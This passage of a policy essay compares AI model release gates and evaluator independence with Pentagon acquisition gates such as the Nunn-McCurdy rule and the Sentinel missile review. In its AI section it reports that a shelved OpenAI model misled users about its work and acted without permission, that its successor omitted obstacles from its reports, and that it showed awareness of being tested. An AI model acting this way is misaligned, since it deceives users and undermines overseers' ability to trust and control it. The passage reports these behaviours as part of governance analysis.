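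Refusing payment helps, but an evaluator can still depend on the developer in other ways. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. The two also intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, though they haven't settled the terms. An evaluator that hopes for better access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it works for free.

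The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might still receive such an offer shouldn't have a deciding role at OpenAI's approval gates, however useful its research is.

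In September, OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for a company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time to repair a security hole is sensible because attackers read reports too. But someone else should write the list, or assessors should at least be free to go beyond it, because the company is unlikely to list a danger it has overlooked.

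### The dismissed researchers

In October, after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. The letter concerns two routes of capture, control of information and pressure on people who object. They wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak and to work with outside safety groups in ways that had been normal a month earlier.

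Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter says he tried to follow company policy while managers were still writing the rules for an unprecedented inquiry. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking to the press.

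OpenAI gives a different account. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed violations of company policy. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged recipient of the information was an outside AI safety organization. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, after the letter appeared, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also says its policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation.

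OpenAI hasn't published enough of the investigation's evidence for outsiders to check its account of the dismissals. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about the facts. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them, and METR will learn less. Many staff had been willing to speak up before the dismissals, when 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development.

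Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise of outside access, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and state clearly how employees may work with safety organizations. Clear rules would protect the company's secrets and its staff. They would also make later disputes easier to judge, because a board member could compare what someone did with what the rules allowed.

### When one government controls another's access

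A government tester that doesn't depend on a company's money may still need permission to test its models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements. According to a Politico report described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers.

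The US reason is plausible for a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Still, the institute lost its chance to test that model before release, even though nobody had challenged its competence or cut its budget. The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But officials can change such decisions within weeks, so they could withdraw access again. British law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but that wouldn't cover a model an American company used only in the US.

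### Five ways to organize the review

An internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a team reports directly to the board and should have unrestricted access to internal information. An auditor could pick ten model releases from the past year and check whether the right person approved each one and had the required evidence at the time, which few outsiders could do well. Gomez and colleagues expect these governance checks to stay valid longer than tests of a model's behavior, which go out of date as models and attacks change.

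The auditors are still employees with salaries and perhaps shares. The paper favors having an internal chief auditor bring in outside specialists, with fewer people seeing the more sensitive information. That adds some independence without giving contractors every secret. An auditor whose bonus rises with the company's share price would also have a reason to go easy on a profitable release.

A board committee has more power but less time. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally requested a delay to a model, and its requests for information held up models on other occasions, according to its chair's testimony, cited by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain. This is good evidence that the committee has affected releases. But all its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company, so they rely on evidence that OpenAI's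 managers prepare.

As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit apart from the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Two recent appointees run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The committee could depend less on managers if it hired a few technical staff who report only to it, which would be fairly cheap.

Outside evaluators paid by the company can bring expertise and an outside view, but the company can replace them. It doesn't control the budget of a government office, and lawmakers can give such an office a legal right to information. But the office depends on politicians, as the cut to the Pentagon's test office showed, and it may struggle to match the labs' salaries. If it works under secret rules, like those of the current US testing framework, it is also harder for outsiders to check whether it has been captured.

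With a common fund, every frontier developer pays a fee, and an independent body uses the money to choose and pay evaluators. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

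The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool achieved alone. Measuring a smokestack again is also easier than repeating a judgment about whether a model is misaligned. And with only about five frontier developers and a handful of qualified evaluators, random assignment would soon send the same people back to the same company. A common fund still looks like the best of these funding options, provided the companies don't choose who runs it.

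| Design | Route it mainly closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Dependence on the project team for information | Pay, careers and a shared outlook, because auditors are employees |
| Board committee | Managers' control over the final decision | Information, unless the committee has its own staff; directors' outside interests |
| Evaluators paid by the company | Shared outlook, in part | Budget, access and hopes of future work |
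| Government office | The company's control of the budget, and of access if the law guarantees it | Political pressure and moves to better-paid jobs at labs |
| Evaluators paid from a common fund | The company's control of the budget and the choice of evaluator | Access, careers and, in a small field, a shared outlook |

A common fund and internal audit would complement each other, since the fund's evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for their income and the auditors would know where to look. A law or contract should guarantee the evaluators' access, because otherwise a company that can't stop their pay could still withhold information from them. A waiting period before an evaluator joins a company would weaken the career incentive but make recruitment somewhat harder.

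None of these arrangements by itself protects employees who speak up. The simplest protection would be to let any employee talk to the gate's reviewers without first notifying the company, and to require the reviewers to keep trade secrets confidential. The company would have to trust the reviewers with more of its secrets, but it wouldn't learn which employee had raised a concern.

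## What happens when a program fails a review

Even an independent review has little effect if a project can fail it and carry on as before. US law penalizes weapons programs most severely for cost growth. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, a program whose costs rise far enough must end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue.

### The Nunn-McCurdy rule

The rule measures the cost of each unit. One measure divides the whole cost of a program, including development, by the number of units. The other counts only procurement. The department compares both with the current baseline and with the original one. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the limits:

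| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Critical | 25 percent | 50 percent |

Reaching any one of these limits is a breach. *Nunn McCurdy Act Background Analysis* (2011) explains that Congress added the original baseline in the fiscal 2006 defense law because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by resetting the current baseline. Suppose a missile's unit cost rises from $100 million to $114 million, the department adopts $114 million as the new baseline, and the cost then rises to $130 million. The program has a significant breach because the cost is 30 percent over the original baseline, even though it is 14 percent over the current one.

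The process has five steps, set out in the U.S. Code and in U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold*:

1. A program manager who has reasonable cause to believe that costs have passed a limit immediately tells the military service's acquisition chief.
2. If the chief confirms the breach, the department notifies Congress within 45 days. It then sends a report that explains the increase and names the officers responsible for controlling costs. A significant breach normally has no further consequence.
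3. After a critical breach, the department can't commit money to major contracts until Congress has received both the report and a certification and has been in session for another 30 days.
4. The Secretary identifies the root cause. With the department's cost assessment office, the Secretary also estimates the cost of finishing the program as planned, of finishing it with reduced requirements, and of buying something else.
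5. The Secretary must terminate the program unless Congress receives the certification within 60 days of the report's due date.

In the certification, the Secretary must find that the program is essential to national security, that no acceptable alternative costs less, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the program is a higher priority than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its management can control costs. If the program continues, the Secretary must restructure it and rescind its most recent milestone approval. The program then needs a new approval before it can sign new contracts or extend old ones, except those the milestone decision authority considers necessary for the restructuring.

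Three of the five findings are about how much the department needs the weapon and what else it could buy. None of them requires evidence that the technology works. The presumption of termination is weaker than it sounds because the official who signs also runs the department that wants the weapon.

Congress added that presumption in 2009. In December 2024, it extended the procedure for critical breaches to highly sensitive classified programs that have entered full development, which were previously exempt. The reports go to the defense committees, so the public may never learn how often those programs breach.

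### How often a breach ends a program

The Congressional Research Service reports 12 critical and 12 significant Nunn-McCurdy breaches over the ten years beginning in 2012, an average of 2.4 a year, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years beginning in 1997. POGO, a watchdog group, complains in its fact sheet *Amend Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that a breach rarely leads to cancellation. Between 2008 and 2011, however, the Pentagon ended at least three programs after critical breaches: the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of ground vehicle radios. Some analysts think the law works well for informing Congress about overruns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2011), though others point out that program managers can sometimes take steps to avoid a breach.

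A low cancellation rate doesn't prove that the certifications were wrong, because some breaches have little to do with bad management. If the Air Force spends $2 billion developing an aircraft and plans to buy 100 of them for $80 million each, each aircraft costs $100 million in all. If it then cuts the order to 40, the same $2 billion is spread over fewer aircraft and the cost of each rises to $130 million. That is a critical breach, even though nothing has gone wrong with the aircraft. The MH-139 helicopter, which guards missile fields, had a similar breach in 2024 after the Air Force cut its planned purchase (Losey (2024), in *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach*).

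The timing of breaches also favors continuing a program. More than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came after Milestone C, when the department had already paid for development. If a program has spent $10 billion and needs $5 billion more, finishing it is cheaper than starting an equally good alternative for $8 billion. Finishing it is sensible, but this reasoning makes a program harder to cancel the longer its problems stay hidden.

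Programs on the middle tier pathway can also fall outside the law, as the Army's augmented-reality headset did. GAO found that the Army produced almost 10,000 headsets over seven years of development, and that soldiers considered them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment. All the headsets will stay in storage. A cost limit might not have exposed these problems, because a program can stay within budget and still produce useless equipment.

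A certification can also turn out badly. The Pentagon certified OCX, the control system for GPS satellites, after a critical breach in 2016, and nine years later the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile about 50 years old. The program passed Milestone B in September 2020. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost had risen by at least 37 percent, a critical breach. Most of the growth came from the silos, launch centers and other ground infrastructure rather than the missile.

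In July 2024 the Pentagon certified the program, concluding that no cheaper alternative would do the job. It estimated the cost at $140.9 billion with changes to the design, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the cost without those changes at nearly $160 billion, so the review may have saved about $19 billion, if the estimates hold.

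The Under Secretary for acquisition also rescinded the Milestone B approval, but work continued during the restructuring. The program tested missile components on the ground and built a full-scale prototype of a silo. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) treats the pause in approval as a chance to correct earlier mistakes, such as an unfinished design for the launch facilities. It also warns that the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. General Dale White, who oversees Sentinel, told reporters that GAO's account "does not reflect where we are today", according to Defense One.

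GAO's July 2026 assessment was still cautious. Only four of the 15 critical technologies were mature, the program had written about 18 percent of its software, and GAO couldn't tell whether the cost and schedule estimates were reliable. The program had also redefined "first flight." In February, the term meant a silo launch in March 2028. Now the first five missiles will launch from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and the first silo launch has moved to spring 2030. Testing earlier under easier conditions is good engineering, but anyone comparing only the "first flight" dates would think the program had sped up.

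Officials plan a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026, according to *Delivering deterrence*, an official military news release on DVIDS. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the new cost figures weren't ready. In October, the Air Force was considering buying land for 120 new silos (Hadley (2026), *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The breach has forced the Pentagon to redo the design and the estimates, which is valuable, but the second Milestone B review seems very unlikely to end in a refusal.

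### A helicopter the Pentagon cancelled

The Army hired Bell Helicopter in 2005 to build the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, a scout based on a civilian model. By 2008 the estimated price per aircraft had risen from about $8.6 million to about $14.5 million, and the first deliveries had slipped from 2009 to 2013. That October the Pentagon declined to certify the program and canceled it.

The helicopter's price had grown by about 69 percent and Sentinel's total cost by 81 percent. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the size of the overrun clearly didn't determine which program survived. The Army could keep flying its existing scout helicopter, the Kiowa Warrior, while it looked for a cheaper replacement. Bell had built only a few prototypes, so there was no large production line to close. With Sentinel, the Pentagon thought it had no alternative, because the Minuteman is aging and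 US policy is to keep nuclear missiles on land.

Decision-makers who have no alternative to a project will almost always judge it essential. An organization that wants a gate to be able to stop a project should therefore maintain a fallback while the project is still going well. AI companies usually have one, because they can keep selling the previous model.

### Waivers, conditions and new baselines

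Most weak programs get something between a clean approval and cancellation. The cost rule has its own waiver for programs like the MH-139. According to the U.S. Code, the Pentagon can leave the milestone approval in place if the breach happened because it ordered fewer units, and the cut wasn't a response to rising costs, delays or technical trouble. Apart from the effect of that cut, unit cost must have grown by less than 5 percent over the current baseline and less than 10 percent over the original. The Pentagon must give Congress its reasons in writing. This is a fairly good model for a waiver because it is narrow and someone outside the Pentagon can check it.

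Conditional approvals vary more. The Air Force planned to decide on the first production of its T-7A training jet in April 2026, before it had much test evidence. The program office told GAO that it would control the risk with explicit decision points before buying later batches. Such a condition can work because the contractor doesn't get the next order until the program meets it. The MH-139 program was heading for full-rate production in the same month with some deficiencies unresolved, and officials said only that they would consider later how to incorporate corrections. That plan depends on goodwill because it has no deadline or money attached.

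Officials can also change what a gate requires. The StormBreaker bomb has to work on several aircraft, but software trouble on the F-35 has delayed its use there by two years and may delay it by two more. The program wants approval for full-rate production to no longer depend on the F-35, so that it can pass that gate in fiscal 2027. This seems reasonable, because the bomb is already in use on another jet and its makers can't fix the F-35's software. But a program with a weaker reason could make the same request, so someone who isn't responsible for the schedule should decide whether to allow the change.

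After a critical breach, the department can revise even the original baseline. If Sentinel's new baseline is $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate. Without a reset, the program would stay in breach permanently, and Congress would get no warning when costs rose again. The department could reset the baseline and still print the first estimate next to the new one in every report.

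### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects, according to the Wall Street Journal's report (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as when it releases a model to users (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

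This is good evidence that the release gate can stop a finished, commercially valuable product, although the decision followed the summer's incidents and the August training pause. The decision also cost less than cancelling a weapon. OpenAI lost some revenue and part of its investment, but it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and could apply what it had learned to the next model.

That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. These omissions are worryingly similar to the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that substantially reduce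 the omissions, but products without those instructions don't benefit.

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, so some of its better scores might reflect better behavior only during tests. OpenAI could make the comparison clearer by publishing all three models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with the score required to pass.

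Jain compared the shelved model with its predecessor. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last one is easy to apply and catches sudden deterioration, as it did here. But it isn't enough when models are becoming more capable. If a model deceives users in one task out of 1,000 and its successor does so at the same rate while handling far more dangerous work, the expected harm rises. The gate also needs an absolute limit that gets stricter as capabilities grow.

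### The models Anthropic had to withdraw

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's article on the licensing system. The government can therefore take a frontier model off the market quickly.

Speed is an advantage when a model is already in use. But the Nunn-McCurdy rule specifies in advance which limit a program must not cross and which findings will let it continue. Export control law has no such criteria for AI safety, so a developer can't prepare for the test, and outsiders can't easily judge whether a model returned because somebody fixed a problem or because the two sides reached a deal. A law on emergency withdrawals could require officials to state the danger, the evidence that would end the withdrawal and the date of the next review, while keeping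 any sensitive details secret.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A company can also avoid failing its own gate by lowering the standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows this, under the conditions described earlier, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

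Under a similar clause in its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some protections also depended partly on whether other developers adopted them.

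The argument is strongest for misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon, a terrorist blocked by OpenAI's filters will use that model instead. The filters then prevent little harm, though they still inconvenience legitimate researchers.

The case for relaxing safeguards because a rival has weaker ones is much weaker for models that might act against their developers' wishes. If two companies each run a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. A rival's carelessness doesn't make the second model any safer. The same is true of security against theft, unless the thief could get an equally good model elsewhere. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should rule out relaxing these safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether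 the condition is met.

When several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer determines how far the others may relax their safeguards, even if they promise, as OpenAI does, to stay more protective than the rival. A better clause would apply only to safeguards against misuse, require an outside body to confirm what the rival had done, and expire after a few months unless the company made the case again.

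Like the Sentinel certification, these clauses allow a project to go ahead because of circumstances outside it, such as an aging missile or a reckless competitor, even if the evidence about the product itself has not improved.

### Who may block a model

The United States could require every frontier developer to undergo a government test that can't block a release. Once a set deadline passed, the developer could release the model even if the testers hadn't finished. This would protect companies from slow reviews and from officials who want to hold up a model for political reasons. The test could still change companies' decisions, because few would want to release a model after government testers had warned them of a serious danger.

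But a company that did want to release it could. A deadline also gives a developer a reason to answer questions slowly, so the clock should start only when the testers have the access they need, and pause whenever the developer keeps them waiting.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision wasn't precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

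A judge can demand evidence, hear the company's side and refuse a politically motivated order, and courts can act within days in an emergency. But the government would have to prove that harm is imminent, and tests showing that a model is able to attack a power grid seldom show that someone is about to use it for that. By the time the government has that proof, the developer may have published the weights.

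The standard is also very high given the cost of a short delay. Suppose holding a model for 30 days costs $2 billion, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the hold would give the developer time to prevent it. The hold is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. If a judge read the standard as requiring that harm be more likely than not, the government would have to show a chance above 50 percent, which is 250 times as high.

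The rules differ most in what happens if nobody acts:

| Rule | Result if nobody acts | Who can change it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy, after a critical breach | The program ends | Secretary of Defense | Five findings, sent to Congress |
| Mandatory test with a deadline | The developer can release the model | Only the developer | Nothing |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer can release the model | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |
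| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | The model stays withdrawn | Commerce Department | No set findings on AI safety |

The Pentagon usually lifts the presumption of termination for weapons programs, so relying on that default alone is risky. Who can lift the presumption and how hard the required findings are to make matter just as much.

A compromise would let a government test office impose one hold of up to 30 days if it had reasonable, written grounds to suspect a severe danger. To extend the hold, the office would have to persuade a court that the risk was serious and that the developer hadn't adequately reduced it, but it wouldn't have to prove that disaster was imminent. The office could still make mistakes, but a mistaken initial hold would delay a company by at most 30 days, and the company would know which finding it had to answer.

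## Whether gates have improved weapons programs

The Pentagon has put weapons programs through milestones since 1964. But it has never run similar programs with and without gates, so researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence. Some have compared programs that met a gate's standard with programs that didn't. Others have checked whether costs grew less after the Pentagon changed its rules.

### Mature technology and cost growth

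The best-known figures are in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), an assessment of 52 programs. Programs that began with mature technology had exceeded their first full estimate of development cost by an average of 4.8 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for those that began with immature technology. On a $2 billion development effort, those overruns would be about $100 million and $700 million. A year later, GAO reported a similar gap, 2.6 percent against 32.3 percent.

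These figures are weaker evidence than they look. GAO follows many of the same programs from year to year, so the later result is hardly a separate confirmation. The better group was also small. In the 2007 report, only 16 percent of systems had fully mature technology when development started, which would be about eight programs in a sample of 52. If one of those eight had doubled in cost instead of growing by 3 percent, the group's average cost growth would have been about 12 percentage points higher. The 2006 report also found that most cost growth appears after the critical design review, which comes well into development. A group with many young programs would therefore show low cost growth for a while, even if its technology were immature.

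The mature programs may also have been easier. A new radio for an existing aircraft is likely to use proven parts and stay near its budget, possibly because the project is simple. CNA, a research organization that works mainly for the Navy, analyzed 176 completed programs and found that complexity was a statistically significant driver of growth in development cost. If complexity explains much of GAO's gap, making a difficult program wait for mature technology will reduce its overrun by less than 30 points, because the program will still be difficult.

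Results from researchers outside GAO have been more mixed. Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012), in *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters*, studied 32 programs from GAO's reports, eight from each of three military services and eight joint ones. Programs with more mature technology at the start had smaller delays and less growth in unit cost. A simple curve fitted the cost data almost perfectly, but the researchers had first grouped the programs by maturity, so the fit is little guide to how far an individual program might be from the curve.

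*The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) did not support the earlier cost result, concluding that mature technology affected only the schedule. A mature design, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was associated with both lower cost growth and shorter delays. Katz's dissertation of the same title reports a lack of evidence that the Pentagon's own maturity guidance, as opposed to GAO's, affected cost growth or delays. The Pentagon's standards may have been too low to matter, or the effect may have been too modest for the data to reveal.

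In a later annual assessment, GAO also found a statistically significant benefit from early design work. Unit costs fell by 13.1 percent in programs that held a system-level preliminary design review before starting development, and rose by 33.6 percent in those that didn't. Unit costs depend partly on how many weapons the Pentagon orders, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the review. Still, the case for checking the design before committing money is at least as strong as the case for checking the technology. The check has to reflect how complete the design really is, though, because a count of drawings that included nearly empty ones would have made the Navy's frigate design look more finished than it was.

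A good standard also does nothing if officials don't apply it. The Pentagon's written policy already supported GAO's approach in 2006, but David Walker, then the head of GAO, complained that decisions on individual programs went against it. GAO reported that the portfolio's development costs went from 27 percent above first estimates in fiscal 2000 to 40 percent above in fiscal 2007, and that the average delay in delivering a first capability grew from 16 months to 21.

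### Reforms and budgets

*Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) is the most thorough study of whether the Pentagon's rules affect costs. McNicol, an economist at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, examined completed programs that entered full development between fiscal 1965 and 2009. For each one, he compared the final cost per unit, including development, with the estimate approved at what is now Milestone B, adjusting for inflation and changes in the number ordered.

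The table shows average cost growth under each set of rules, with the number of programs in brackets. It separates years when budgets for new weapons were tight from years when they were generous.

| Fiscal years when programs entered development | Tight budgets | Generous budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 74% (16) | None |
| 1970–1982 | 37% (49) | 13% (6) |
| 1983–1989 | 34% (11) | 20% (29) |
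| 1990–1993 and 2001–2009 | 40% (15) | 2% (11) |
| 1994–2000 | 31% (19) | None |

Average cost growth halved after July 1969, when Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard changed the rules. Until then, the Pentagon had preferred "total package" contracts, in which a company fixed its price for both developing and producing a weapon before doing most of the development. Packard banned those contracts and added a gate before technology development, so that programs would deal with their riskiest technology before entering full development. He also encouraged programs to build and test prototypes before that stage. Later reforms made no further significant difference, which McNicol attributes to Packard's main rules staying in force.

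The Pentagon had milestones both before and after 1969, so this compares two kinds of gate. It suggests that a gate's content matters a good deal, since two milestones and a review by the Secretary's staff had not prevented average growth of 74 percent.

The comparison of 74 with 37 percent isn't conclusive. If the reforms had done nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time by one test and 10 percent by another. The result is much stronger in a statistical model of 149 programs that also accounts for budgets, but it depends heavily on a few programs with extreme cost growth. Costs grew by at least 134 percent in three of the 16 programs from before the reforms, compared with two of the 94 approved in tight budget years afterwards. When McNicol removed the extreme cases and the total package contracts, most of the apparent effect of the reforms was no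 longer statistically significant. Packard's reforms seem to have prevented some very bad outcomes but done much less for ordinary programs.

The gate doesn't account for all of that improvement either. McNicol (2018), in *Have Changes in Acquisition Policy Influenced Cost Growth*, lists ten programs that used total package contracts, including some from the 1970s and 1980s. Their costs grew by an average of 86 percent, and only one program's costs grew by less than 50 percent. McNicol thinks the ban on these contracts explains a substantial part of the fall in cost growth after 1969.

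The same paper describes a case closer to an experiment, in which Congress let the Pentagon exempt ten programs from most of its acquisition regulations in the late 1980s. Their costs grew by an average of 48.6 percent, compared with 20 percent for all programs approved during that period of generous budgets. This counts against the view that regulation causes overruns, but the group was small and the Pentagon chose the programs itself. McNicol cautions that a convincing argument would need to trace which rules the programs escaped and how that affected their costs.

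Budgets mattered about as much as the rules. In McNicol's model, cost growth was 28 percentage points lower, other things being equal, for programs approved when money was plentiful. In lean years, competition for funds gives the military services more reason to submit low estimates. In the decades after Packard, costs grew by 15 percent on average for programs that were approved in tight years and finished while budgets were still tight, but by 45 percent for those that lasted into a period of generous budgets. Some of the longer-lasting programs used the new money to add capabilities. Others had probably been underfunded from the start and would otherwise have delivered a worse weapon, which cost figures wouldn't have shown.

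McNicol also estimated where the overruns came from, using 45 programs approved between 1987 and 2002. Their costs grew by an average of 37 percent:

- About 12 points came from decisions to buy more capability than originally planned.
- About 21 points came from unrealistic estimates that officials had accepted at Milestone B.
- At most 4 points came from later management failures and outside events.

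Milestone B is supposed to catch unrealistic estimates, so this reflects badly on it. McNicol suggests several reasons why reviewers let them through when budgets were tight. The staff may have had too many troubled programs to examine properly. The services may have fought harder against any change that would delay a program or raise its price. Or senior officials may have understood the risk and accepted it, because the alternatives were to cancel programs, delay them or buy less capable weapons. Better evidence would help overloaded staff, but not if officials already understood the risk and chose to accept it.

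An earlier study by the same institute found that cost growth had neither improved nor worsened significantly under different acquisition policies, as Breaking Defense's *Acquisition Reforms Don't Cut Costs Kendall Cites Study* (2015) reported. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told Congress about it in January 2015. The study had no comparable data from before 1970, so it compared different versions of Packard's system with one another. McNicol objects to the conclusion some people drew from such results, that oversight has no effect.

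GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2017) found that $476 billion of the portfolio's $484 billion in total cost growth had occurred at least five years earlier, and took this as a sign of recent improvement. The Pentagon may have become better at managing programs, but some of the improvement may also have come from tighter defense budgets. In McNicol's model, programs add about 3.8 percentage points of cost growth in each year of generous budgets after approval and only about 0.6 in each year of tight ones.

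### The middle tier

Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 for weapons that the military could prototype or field within five years. Programs on this route skip Milestones A, B and C. The law also doesn't classify them as major programs, however much they cost. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the largest middle-tier programs.

The middle-tier route works best for weapons that are nearly ready, but the rules don't require them to be. Under Pentagon policy, the route isn't for programs that focus mainly on developing technology, yet programs may use it to mature a capability before moving to another route. A program manager could reasonably read the policy as either excluding or allowing a weapon with an unproven engine.

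Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO reviewed entered the middle tier with immature technology, according to its July 2026 assessment. Some had technologies at only level 3 or 4 on the readiness scale. Of the eight current programs in this comparison, seven still have immature technology. Eleven programs started without identifying any critical technologies, so nobody had checked whether those technologies were mature. If these programs are among the 40, the number that started with immature technology could be higher than 18.

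The results have been slow. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber started on the middle tier, the fast route, then moved to the traditional route, and now expects to deliver a first capability 14 years after it began. Two hypersonic missile programs have each delayed leaving the middle tier by at least a year. The Navy ended its work on a third hypersonic missile early, without delivering anything. A program can therefore leave the middle tier on time or early without giving troops anything they can use.

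GAO contrasts these programs with the F-15EX fighter, which entered with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so the comparison has the same weakness as the cost figures from the 2000s. The F-15EX is still a fair example of the kind of program that suits the fast route.

The traditional route hasn't done well either. The expected time from program start to first capability now averages just over 12 years, excluding six programs with no current delivery date. The official dates may also be too optimistic. Over the past year, two programs formally delayed their first capability by about a year or more, but eight others postponed tests or reviews required before first capability without changing the date for it.

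A direct comparison of the two averages would be unfair because the traditional route handles submarines and nuclear missiles. But the middle tier is reasonable evidence that removing gates is not enough to make programs fast. Engineers need time to turn a laboratory component into a working weapon, whether or not a board reviews the results. GAO recommended that programs on the fast route either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

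### GAO's case for smaller steps

GAO no longer thinks that improving the old milestones would be enough. For several years it has criticized what it calls linear development, in which officials fix a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule early. Officials then measure the program against those targets for a decade or more, by which time a weapon that meets every requirement can be obsolete.

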